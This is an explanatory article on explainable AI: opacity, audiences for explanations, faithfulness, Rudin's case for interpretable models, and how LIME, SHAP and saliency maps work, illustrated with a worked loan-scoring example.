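# Actionable and Selective Explanations of Opaque Machine-Learning Models, and Whether Explanations Build Trust

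## Why opaque models are explained, and to whom

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples rather than hand-written rules. A developer collects past cases and runs a training procedure that adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs fit them. The finished function is called a model. It takes in features, which are single items of input such as a person's income or a word in a text, and returns an output such as a category or a score. Lenders use models to estimate whether an applicant will repay, doctors use them in diagnosis, and judges in some countries see a model's estimate of how likely a defendant is to offend again.

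Many of these models are opaque, meaning that people cannot follow the path from input to output. The textbook chapter *Explainability* observes that developers often turn to machine learning because nobody knows how to write fixed rules for the task. It is therefore unsurprising that nobody can read the rules off the resulting model either. The field of explainable AI (XAI) tries to tell people what such models do, either by building models simple enough to read or by applying a separate explanation method to a finished model.

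### What makes a model opaque

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) restates Burrell's 2016 classification, which traces opacity to scale and complexity, to corporate or state secrecy, and to the reader's lack of technical training.

Complexity makes a model opaque to everyone, including the people who built it. A neural network, the type of model behind most current image and language systems, passes its input through long chains of weighted sums, which can involve millions of interdependent weights. Few of those weights correspond to anything a person would recognise, so having full access to them does not explain the model. The training procedure is also hard to follow, according to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026). A developer may therefore find it as hard to explain why the network learned its particular weights as to explain how it produced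 a single output.

A model can also be opaque because it is secret. Courts in the United States use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to estimate the risk of reoffending. Its maker keeps the model proprietary, although the documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand. Researchers have since used the same data to train a scorecard that is about as accurate as the commercial tools and that a judge can read in full. It adds up a few points for age at release, number of prior arrests and any prior arrest for a misdemeanour, then compares the total with a threshold.

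Opacity that comes from a lack of training depends on the reader. A regression formula that a statistician understands at a glance may mean nothing to the customer whose application it scored.

An owner can end secrecy by publishing the model, and plainer writing helps readers who lack technical background, but neither makes a complex model understandable. Most explanation methods are meant to deal with this complexity. Some only require sending inputs to a model and recording its outputs, so outside auditors also use them on models whose owners disclose nothing.

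An organisation that adopts a model partly decides how complex it is. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that decision-makers control how technically opaque a system is through their choice of algorithm, that an opaque model often performs only slightly better than an explainable one, and that opacity may help decision-makers avoid accountability. It concludes that nobody should take an organisation's claims about opacity at face value. The textbook chapter is more cautious, noting that practitioners usually expect readable models to be less accurate on many problems, or at least to take more work to build. The case for a readable model is probably strongest when the input is a short table of facts about a person, as with the scorecard or a loan file, and much weaker for photographs or speech.

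### A loan refusal as an example

An invented case makes it easier to see what an explanation has to do. A lender scores every applicant with this formula:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 4 × years in the current job

Income and debt are in thousands. The lender grants the loan if the score is at least 40 and refuses it otherwise. One applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and one year in her current job. She scores 60 − 36 + 4 = 28, and the lender turns her down. Some explanation methods compare one case with another, so the example also includes a reference applicant. This applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and five years in the job, scores 70 and gets the loan.

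| Feature | Applicant | Points | Reference applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 30 | +60 | 40 | +80 |
| Debt (thousands) | 12 | −36 | 10 | −30 |
| Years in current job | 1 | +4 | 5 | +20 |
| Score | | 28 | | 70 |

A real opaque model has no readable formula like this one. The example has one so that anybody can use it to check whether a method's explanation of the refusal is true.

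### Who asks for an explanation

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argued that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without saying to whom. They distinguished six roles, including people who may never deal with the system at all but whose personal data went into training it. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, use a shorter list of four groups and rate what each typically knows about the field of application and about the technology. For the loan, their groups look like this:

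| Party | In the loan case | Knowledge of the field | Technical knowledge | A question from this party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decided about | The applicant | Low | Low | What could I do differently next time? |
| Professional who receives advice | The loan officer | High | Low | Should I follow this score or override it? |
| Developer | The engineer who built the model | Low | High | Is the model working as intended? |
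| Auditor | A compliance officer | Medium | Medium | Do men and women with the same finances get the same result? |

The ratings are rough, because some applicants are accountants and, as Dhar and colleagues note, one person can hold several roles, as when a developer audits a model. The applicant's and developer's questions come almost word for word from Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019). *Explaining Explanations in AI* contrasts what a system's builders want to know with what concerns the people subject to its decisions.

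If the lender gave all four of them the formula, the applicant could work out that less debt, more income or more time in her job would raise her score. She would still have to find out which of these changes she could make and how large a change would be enough.

An explanation would show the loan officer how the model arrived at a score of 28, but not whether people with that score usually fail to repay. Knowing how a model used its inputs is not evidence that the model is right. To decide whether to override the score, the officer needs the model's record on similar applicants or a reason to doubt the score in this case, such as an outdated debt figure.

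The developer already has the model's formula, but she needs to find the cases where it goes wrong and the faults in the data that caused them. She can use technical output that would be useless to a customer. According to a 2020 study cited in the textbook chapter, debugging is by far the most common use of explanation methods. Engineers have therefore been the main users, which matters when judging claims about what explanations do for the public.

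The auditor could quickly confirm that the formula does not include sex. The formula could still disadvantage women, because years in the current job may be lower on average for people who have taken time out to raise children. To find out whether it does, the auditor needs the scores of many applicants, and this one refusal hardly helps.

So even a full disclosure of a very simple model leaves most of the four questions at least partly open. The same is true in medicine. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) reports that clinicians want to inspect how much each feature contributed to a prediction, patients need an understandable account that does not alarm them, and data scientists look at the contributions across cases. The paper also cites experiments in which explanations that did not suit their readers led them to rely on the system inappropriately, even though the underlying evidence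 was technically correct.

The parties can also have conflicting goals. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a lender may worry that applicants who understand its system too well will game it. An applicant, however, may want to understand the system well enough to challenge the decision. By deciding how much to explain, the lender therefore also decides how easily applicants can contest its refusals.

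### Terms for judging an explanation

A complete explanation gives every cause or every step behind an output. For the loan, that is the whole calculation from the three inputs to 28, and the threshold of 40. A selective explanation gives only some of the causes, such as that the applicant's debt is too high. An actionable explanation tells a particular reader something they can act on, such as that every thousand of debt the applicant pays off adds 3 points.

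Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), writing about language-processing models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can be either one without the other. If the lender writes to the applicant that her poor repayment record led to the refusal, she may well believe it, but it is false because the formula doesn't include repayment record. If the lender writes that one more year in her job would have counted exactly as much as 2,000 more in income, she may find that odd, but it is correct because both add 4 points.

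Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, whereas an unconvincing explanation would at least have made the judge wary.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right also cannot establish that it is faithful, since people who already understood the model would not need an explanation. Better decisions do not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users do better at their task because they accept answers with sensible-looking highlights and become suspicious of the others. The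 highlights are useful to them, but have no connection with how the model reached its answers. An experiment that measured only users' success would still count this system as a good explainer.

Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. They may delete the words an explanation marks as important and see whether the model's output changes. They may also look for two models that make the same decisions but receive different explanations, on the assumption that models which always agree must reason the same way. That assumption and those behind other tests are open to doubt. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the tests can capture different aspects of faithfulness and that their results can vary between tasks and models, and treats the problem as unsolved.

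Strict faithfulness may also be an unrealistic requirement. An explanation normally approximates a more complicated process, so it loses information and will differ from what the model does on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should state how faithful a method is, for which models and kinds of input, instead of classifying methods as faithful or unfaithful. The loan example avoids these difficulties because anyone can put the numbers into the formula.

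### The DARPA programme and the expectation of trust

Much of the expectation that explanations will make people trust AI systems, and trust them rightly, goes back to a research programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA formulated the programme in 2015, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). According to its official page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the programme aimed to produce more explainable models while keeping prediction accuracy high, and to enable users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the new generation of AI systems.

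The intended user was someone who works with a system. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective applicants, described an analyst who must decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue and an operator who directs autonomous vehicles. The loan officer is the equivalent user in the loan example. The briefing lists questions such a user would ask the system, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" It does not include anyone in the loan applicant's position, who never uses the system and wants to change or contest its result.

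Gunning also set out how the programme would measure success. Users would rate how clear and useful an explanation was. Evaluators would separately test whether users could predict what the system would do, whether they did their task better, and whether their trust and future use of the system were appropriate. Because the aim was appropriate trust, an increase in trust would not always count as success.

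Others have stated the aim more loosely. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) describes a common assumption that explainability in itself raises users' trust, and tests it against published studies. Even Jacovi and Goldberg, writing about systems that assist human decision-makers, say an explanation should both increase trust and help the user tell whether a decision is likely to be correct. These goals are compatible as long as the model is right. When the model has scored a reliable borrower at 28, an explanation that increases the loan officer's trust makes the officer more likely to follow the score and less likely to catch the mistake.

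## The kinds of explanation method

Surveys of explainable AI usually first separate readable models from methods that explain an opaque model after it has been trained. They then classify these methods by how much access they need to the model, how many of its outputs they explain, and what form the explanation takes.

### How surveys sort the methods

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough for people to follow its computation. Surveys also call such models transparent, intrinsic or ante-hoc. Arrieta and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): Concepts, Taxonomies, Opportunities and Challenges toward Responsible AI*, distinguish three degrees of transparency. A person can work through a simulatable model unaided, as with the loan formula. In a decomposable model, every input, weight and calculation makes sense by itself. If the loan formula had 500 features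 instead of three, it would still be decomposable, but nobody could work through it unaided. An algorithmically transparent model can be analysed mathematically, though the reader may need tools to do so.

Post-hoc methods explain a finished model. A model-agnostic method uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. A model-specific method also uses the model's internals, such as its gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with small changes to the input or to a number inside the model.

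A local explanation covers one output and a global explanation covers the whole model. The distinction applies to readable models too. Speith (2022) points out in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* that a very large decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) may be hard to understand as a whole, while the path a single case takes through it is easy to trace.

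Explanations also differ in form: they can be numbers, rules, examples, pictures or text.

A method's position on one axis does not determine its position on the others, but some combinations are much more common in practice. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of software that analyses tissue images, finds that most methods in that field are post-hoc, model-specific and local. The review also counts attention weights as intrinsic explanations. A network calculates these numbers to set how strongly each part of the input affects the next step, so they are part of the model's own computation, but they are not necessarily understandable.

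### Why surveys place the same method differently

The surveys differ, for example, in how they classify LIME, a method that fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around one case. Arrieta and colleagues list it under both simplification and local explanation. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2021) lists it under simplification only, and another survey that Speith reviewed calls it a feature importance method. All of these labels are correct, because LIME builds a simplified model for a single case and returns a weight for each feature. The labels differ because the surveys sort methods by different properties.

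Counterfactual explanations state how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. Surveys classify them even less consistently. Arrieta and colleagues discuss them under feature relevance, Belle and Papantonis label them local, and a third survey in Speith's comparison treats them as examples, presumably because the altered input describes a possible case.

The classification of influence functions is harder to defend. These trace an output back to the training cases behind it. Both Arrieta and colleagues and Belle and Papantonis file them under feature relevance, although the result is a list of training cases and doesn't directly describe features. Both surveys also call the method model-agnostic, but it needs the model's gradients, which would make it model-specific under the pathology review's definition. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution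 in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid the confusion by grouping methods by whether they attribute an output to the input features, the training data or the model's internal components.

Speith attributes part of the problem to diagrams that show "local", "visual", "simplification" and "feature relevance" side by side as if they were alternatives, even though LIME fits all four. He proposes using a separate axis for each property and allowing several entries on an axis. Four years later the basic axes are still standard, and Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, notes that methods that combine several techniques can have several valid labels.

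Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, find that most surveys concentrate on explaining a model's predictions. They also want explanations of the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process and the model's quality. An explanation of the model's quality would cover its record on similar applicants, which the loan officer needs.

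### How the main post-hoc methods work

A surrogate is a readable model that approximates an opaque one. To build it, a developer collects inputs, records the opaque model's output for each, and trains a simple model, such as a short decision tree, to reproduce those outputs. She then checks how often the two models agree on new inputs. A surrogate can cover the whole model or, as with LIME, only inputs close to one case. A surrogate that agrees with the model on some cases may still disagree on others. The rule "refuse if debt is above 11" matches the lender's formula for both the loan applicant and the reference applicant. But someone with an income of 50, a debt of 12 and one year in the job scores 68 under the formula and gets the loan, while the rule would refuse it.

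A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. The developer sets that feature to the same value in every case in a dataset, leaves the other features alone, runs the model and averages the outputs. She repeats this for a range of values and plots the averages. With only the two loan applicants as data, setting debt to 10 gives scores of 34 and 70, an average of 52. Setting it to 12 gives 28 and 64, an average of 46. The line falls by 3 points per thousand, as it should. In an opaque model, a feature that raises the output for half the cases and lowers it for the other half may produce a flat line, because the effects can cancel out in the average. Individual conditional expectation plots show these differences by drawing one line per case. Both kinds of plot can include impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job.

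Prototypes are representative cases. A lender might teach its loan officers what a typical refusal looks like by showing them a few applications that the model refuses with great certainty. People often explain things to each other with examples like these. But Belle and Papantonis warn that an example does not show which of its parts influenced the model, so the reader has to guess.

Influence functions also return cases, but these are the training cases that most affected a particular output. The direct way to find them is to delete one training case, retrain the model and see what changes, which takes far too long when there are many cases. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

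change in error on the case of interest ≈ (1/n) × g₁ᵀ H⁻¹ g₂

Here n is the number of training cases, g₁ is the gradient of the model's error on the case of interest with respect to its weights, and g₂ is the same gradient for the training case to be deleted. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error, which describes how that error curves as the weights change. A large positive result means that deleting the training case would make the model worse on the case of interest. Developers can use these results to find mislabelled data. According to Zhang and colleagues, the estimate assumes that the error is convex, and H takes a lot of computation for large models. Deleting cases one at a time also misses their joint effects. If the same wrong record appears twice in the training data, removing one copy may change very little.

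Concept-based explanations use ideas that people recognise in place of raw features, which helps most with images, where a single pixel means nothing. The best-known method, TCAV, tests whether a concept such as "striped" matters to a class such as "zebra". The developer collects images with and without stripes, records the activations (the numbers that one layer of the network produces for each image), and trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier gives the direction in which activations become "more striped". TCAV then calculates how fast the zebra score changes as the activations move in that direction, as *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes. The final TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which this change is positive. The developer has to think of the concept beforehand. Other methods search the activations for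 important directions automatically, but people may not be able to interpret those directions.

Concepts can also be built into the model. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) discusses concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of human-understandable concepts and then calculate the output from those alone. The second step can be fully readable, but the first is often still done by an ordinary opaque network.

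Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internal components, such as single neurons, layers or small groups of connected parts called circuits, to reverse-engineer how the network produces a particular behaviour. A common experiment, activation patching, runs the network three times. The researcher first runs it on a normal input and stores its activations, then runs it on a corrupted input that spoils the answer. In the third run, she uses the corrupted input again but copies in one component's stored activation from the normal run. If the correct answer returns, that component carries information the answer depends on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, stresses that a mechanistic explanation holds only for a stated behaviour and set of examples, and that researchers should test it by intervening on the network. Most post-hoc methods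 do not meet this standard. Finding the right components is hard because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a larger set of candidate features that they hope are easier to interpret.

The table places these families on the axes, together with feature attributions, counterfactuals, text explanations and anchors. Anchors are rules that are almost always enough to determine one output. The last column gives a typical question and a reader who might ask it.

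| Family | Stage | Model access | Scope | Form | Question and reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecards, rule lists, additive models | Inherent | Full model | Both | Formula, rules, curves | How does the lender score everyone? (auditor) |
| Surrogates | Post-hoc | Agnostic | Both | Rules, small tree or formula | Roughly what policy does the model follow? (auditor) |
| Partial dependence plots | Post-hoc | Agnostic | Global | Graph | How does the average score move with debt? (developer) |
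| Feature attributions | Post-hoc | Either | Mostly local | Numbers, heat maps | Which inputs lowered this score? (loan officer) |
| Anchors | Post-hoc | Agnostic | Local | Rule | Which facts were enough for this refusal? (loan officer) |
| Counterfactuals | Post-hoc | Either | Local | Altered case | What change would have got me the loan? (applicant) |
| Prototypes | Either | Either | Both | Examples | What does a typical refusal look like? (loan officer) |
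| Influence functions | Post-hoc | Specific | Mostly local | Training cases | Which past cases led to this error? (developer) |
| Concept-based methods | Either | Specific | Both | Number per concept | Does the model use signs that I know? (doctor) |
| Internal-component analysis | Post-hoc | Specific | Both | Circuit, scores for parts | Which part of the network does this? (developer) |
| Text explanations | Mostly post-hoc | Either | Mostly local | Sentences | Why did you refuse me, in plain words? (applicant) |

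### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

Developers need post-hoc methods only when they have chosen an opaque model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that they should build inherently interpretable models instead of opaque ones for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, such as bail or medical treatment.

Rudin first argues that for tables of meaningful features, complex and simple models often perform about equally well. The DARPA programme's call for proposals contained a graph in which more readable models predict less well, but she points out that it had no data behind it and no units on its axes. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. Readable models predicted just as well, and one won a prize.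 Readability can also improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and correcting the data brought significant gains.

Her second premise is that post-hoc explanations cannot be fully faithful. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, people could use the explanation and discard the model. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time misrepresents it in a tenth of cases, and the reader cannot tell which. A surrogate can also reproduce the model's outputs using different variables. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating the risk of reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a surrogate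 can use race to reproduce scores that a model calculated without it.

An explanation can also be correct but leave out too much. For example, a heat map shows which pixels affected an image classifier's output, but not how the classifier used them.

Rudin's remaining premises concern the people who use the model. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to consider that themselves, and she suspects that many do not know this. A readable model would make the omission obvious. COMPAS also needs more than 130 items of information per person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error.

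Her alternative is a model from an algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ. When λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, it produces a list of three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The list's error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. Many people would object to its use of sex, and they can do so because they can read the rules.

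Rudin also gives a reason to expect such models in many fields. Many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. A larger and more varied set is more likely to include a simple model. She presents this argument as a theory, and although it is plausible, it doesn't guarantee that the set for any particular dataset will include one.

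The premise about faithfulness follows from Rudin's definition of an explanation as a second model that replicates most of the first, so it does not apply to every partial statement. For example, telling the loan applicant that a smaller debt would have raised her score leaves out most of the formula, but it is entirely true.

### Replies to Rudin

Photographs and text are the obvious hard cases for interpretable models. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has a large advantage on images, and she offers a network that compares parts of a picture with prototypes it learned in training. It might classify a bird as a sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training images. The model actually uses these comparisons to classify the picture, and it is nearly as accurate as the network it was adapted from. But a neural network still measures the similarity, so a reader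 can see that two heads count as alike without knowing why. For language models, *Triadic Fusion* calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a central tension. The survey *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) suggests that complexity is likely to help when the relationship to be learned is complex and there are enough data to cover it widely.

Companies have a commercial reason to resist readable models, since few customers would pay for each use of three published rules. Rudin sees policy as the only solution. She suggests forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists or, more modestly, requiring companies to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. She accepts that too broad a ban could discourage companies from taking part. Applicants could game a published score, but she answers that in a well-designed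 system the way to improve one's credit score is to become a better borrower. Her answer works for features such as paying off debt, but less well for those that only correlate with repayment.

Speith notes that readable models, such as rule lists and linear models, can become black boxes when they have very many rules or parameters, and may then need post-hoc methods themselves. Rudin answers that a large model can still give a short explanation for each case. That would help the loan applicant, but not an auditor who has to assess the whole model.

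*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train. Rudin considers the extra time minor compared with the consequences of using a flawed model in court or in a hospital.

### How large the accuracy gap is for tables

Loan files and criminal records are tables, so Rudin's claim about accuracy matters most for tabular data. On such data, very simple models are less accurate than the best ones. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, rates models by Elo, the chess rating system. A lead of 400 points means winning about ten comparisons out of eleven. Linear models, which have the same form as the loan formula, scored between 856 and 919, and the best model scored 1,569. Elo ignores the size of each win, but the best model on each dataset also had,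 on average, about 31% less error than a tuned linear model. In later TabArena results in *TabAbax* (2026), linear models still rank below a random forest (an average of many decision trees) with default settings.

Linear models are a poor test of Rudin's claim, however, because more flexible readable models exist. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

score = f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(years in current job)

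Debt might then lower the score by few points up to 5,000 and by many beyond 20,000, and a reader could see this from the curve. The explainable boosting machine is a widely used model of this type. In a 2026 study of cardiovascular screening, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, it scored 0.8430, against 0.8440 for an opaque model pretrained on tables. It was no worse than any rival within a margin of 0.005 that the researchers had set beforehand. It also took only a tenth of a second to process 88,413 people, while the pretrained model needed about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

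Results across many datasets are mixed. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) reports that on regression tasks, where the output is a number, explainable boosting machines ranked ahead of XGBoost, a popular opaque model, but still trailed other opaque models. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) finds that XGBoost still has an advantage over additive models. The paper's model, CALM, lets a feature's curve depend on conditions in other features, and closes a median of 37% of the gap on regression and 31% on classification. On bicycle-hire data, CALM closed 62% of the gap with about five of these conditional effects and 85% with about ten, so the developer could choose how much readability to give up to narrow the gap on that dataset.

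Rudin is therefore right that opaque models are not always more accurate, though they often are somewhat more accurate, as her critics argue. A lender can find out whether this is true for its own loans only by training a good additive model on the same data and comparing the errors. Rudin's more modest proposal would require companies to publish that comparison.

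## How feature attributions are computed and how far they describe the model

A lender that keeps an opaque model because it predicts better needs a post-hoc method to explain individual refusals. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes feature attribution as an extremely popular choice. It assigns each feature a number meant to measure how much that feature contributed to the output. But "contributed" can mean several things, and different methods compute different quantities.

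### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. For a text classifier, the steps are:

1. List the words in the text. LIME treats each word as present or absent, even if the classifier itself works with features that nobody could read. For a photograph, patches of similar neighbouring pixels take the place of words.
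2. Make many copies of the text and delete a random selection of words from each.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that depends on how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the recorded outputs from a small number of words, K. The K weights in this formula are the explanation.

LIME looks for the simple formula g that minimises

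L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = sum over all copies of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the opaque model, z is a perturbed copy and z′ is the list of words present in it. L measures how badly g reproduces f near the original. The closeness weight is π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω penalizes complexity by ruling out any formula with more than K words. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME picks K words with lasso, a regression technique that sets most weights to zero, then fits their weights by ordinary least squares.

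Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and correctly classified 94% of held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belong to the atheism group. The classifier had learned a coincidental pattern in the dataset, which its accuracy did not reveal.

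For the loan applicant, LIME would vary her income, debt and years in the job by small random amounts. The scores follow the formula exactly, so the fit returns its weights of 2, −3 and 4. Suppose the lender then adds a rule that takes off 12 points if income is below 35 and debt is above 11. The applicant meets both conditions, so her score falls from 28 to 16. If σ is so small that only copies with incomes between 29 and 31 and debts between 11.5 and 12.5 count, they all lose the 12 points. LIME then returns 2, −3 and 4 again, and these weights do not reflect the new rule. With a larger σ, some copies have debts below 11 and keep the 12 points, so debt gets a larger negative weight. Both results correctly describe the formula over some range of cases. The developer chooses that range, and an applicant who sees only the weights cannot tell what it was.

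Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. The list of present and absent parts may not be able to express what the model uses. For example, if a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no selection of patches can explain this. A model may be so irregular around the case that no linear formula fits. LIME can measure how well its formula reproduces the model's outputs on the copies. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users this figure.

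### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. For a model, the players are the features and the payoff is the difference between its outputs for the case and for a reference. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the attribution method SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on Shapley values in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

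To calculate the values, start with the reference applicant and change one feature at a time to the refused applicant's value. Note how much the score moves at each step. Then repeat this for every possible order of the features, and average each feature's changes. Written as a formula, the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features. S stands for each set of features that does not include i, in turn, and |S| is the number of features in that set. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and all others have the reference values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

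In the original loan formula, each feature moves the score by the same amount in every order, so there is nothing to average:

- income: 2 × (30 − 40) = −20
- debt: −3 × (12 − 10) = −6
- years in current job: 4 × (1 − 5) = −16

The three numbers sum to −42, which is the difference between the scores, 28 − 70.

Lundberg and Lee require three properties, or axioms, of an attribution:

- Local accuracy: the contributions must sum to the difference between the output and the reference output. Other papers call this completeness.
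- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall.

They prove that among methods that return one additive number per feature, only Shapley values have all three. LIME also fits an additive formula, but its inventors chose the closeness weights by rule of thumb, so its results can violate local accuracy or consistency. Lundberg and Lee showed that the same kind of regression yields Shapley values if a copy with k of the M features present has the weight

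(M − 1) / [ (M choose k) × k × (M − k) ]

These weights are largest for copies that keep almost all or almost none of the features. The resulting method, Kernel SHAP, estimates the values from a sample of feature combinations. This is useful in practice because an exact calculation has to consider every combination, and 20 features have more than a million.

The 12-point penalty makes the order of the features matter. The refused applicant now scores 16, so there are 54 points to divide. If income changes first, it costs 20 points, because the reference applicant's debt of 10 is too low for the penalty. Changing the debt afterwards then costs 6 points plus the penalty, 18 in total. If debt changes first, it costs 6 points and income costs 32. Income comes first in half of the orders, which gives these averages:

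- income: (−20 − 32) / 2 = −26
- debt: (−18 − 6) / 2 = −12
- years in current job: −16

The Shapley value has split the penalty into 6 points for income and 6 for debt. The attributions sum to −54, as local accuracy requires. But the lender never deducts 6 points as a penalty, only 12 or none. If the applicant reduced her debt to 10 and changed nothing else, she would gain 18 points, although the attribution for debt is only −12. The feature with the largest attribution is not necessarily the one she should change.

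*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) criticises equal splitting because it ignores how the model behaves between the two cases. The paper proposes an attribution that accounts for all possible transitions from one case to the other. A lender could also avoid the problem by reporting the penalty as a separate item, though this would make the explanation longer.

### The choice of reference

An attribution depends on what the developer compares the case with. The table uses the original formula without the penalty. The second applicant, from the earlier surrogate example, also got the loan and had an income of 50, a debt of 12 and one year in the job.

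| Reference | Reference score | Income | Debt | Years in job | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant | 70 | −20 | −6 | −16 | −42 |
| Second successful applicant | 68 | −40 | 0 | 0 | −40 |
| Average of the two | 69 | −30 | −3 | −8 | −41 |
| All features at zero | 0 | +60 | −36 | +4 | +28 |

All four rows satisfy local accuracy. In the second row, the applicant's debt and short time in the job contribute nothing to the refusal, because the successful applicant had the same debt and time in the job. In the last row, her income counts in her favour. A lender could choose the reference that suits it and its arithmetic would still be correct, so such an explanation is hard to interpret unless it names the reference.

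SHAP usually compares a case with many others, such as the training data, which makes correlated features a problem. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the expected output given the values of the features in S. Suppose the lender's records include age, which the formula does not use. Younger people tend to have spent less time in their current jobs, so learning that an applicant is 22 lowers her expected score. This conditional version of SHAP therefore gives age a negative attribution, although changing the age on the form would not change the score.

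To simplify the calculation, developers often assume that the features are independent. This marginal version gives age an attribution of zero, but it can require running the model on impossible cases, as partial dependence plots do. An engineer who wants to know whether the formula uses age needs the marginal version, while an auditor who suspects that the formula indirectly disadvantages young people may learn more from the conditional one. The axioms do not settle which version to use because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses, they determine a single attribution only after the developer has fixed v, and different choices of v lead to different results.

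### Gradient saliency maps

For image classifiers, developers often use saliency maps, which mark the pixels the output is most sensitive to. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, take a network's score for one class, such as "dog", and differentiate it with respect to every pixel while keeping the network's weights fixed. The derivatives measure how fast the score changes when a pixel changes slightly, and a single backward pass calculates all of them. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, one for each colour channel, and the map shows the largest absolute value of the three.

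A bright spot therefore marks a pixel where a small change would strongly affect the score. The map does not show whether making that pixel lighter or darker would raise the score, or how much of the score comes from it. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and the maps do contain information about where objects are. When the team used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, the error rate was 46.4%, although nobody had trained the network on object positions. The winner, which had trained on positions, had an error rate of 29.9%.

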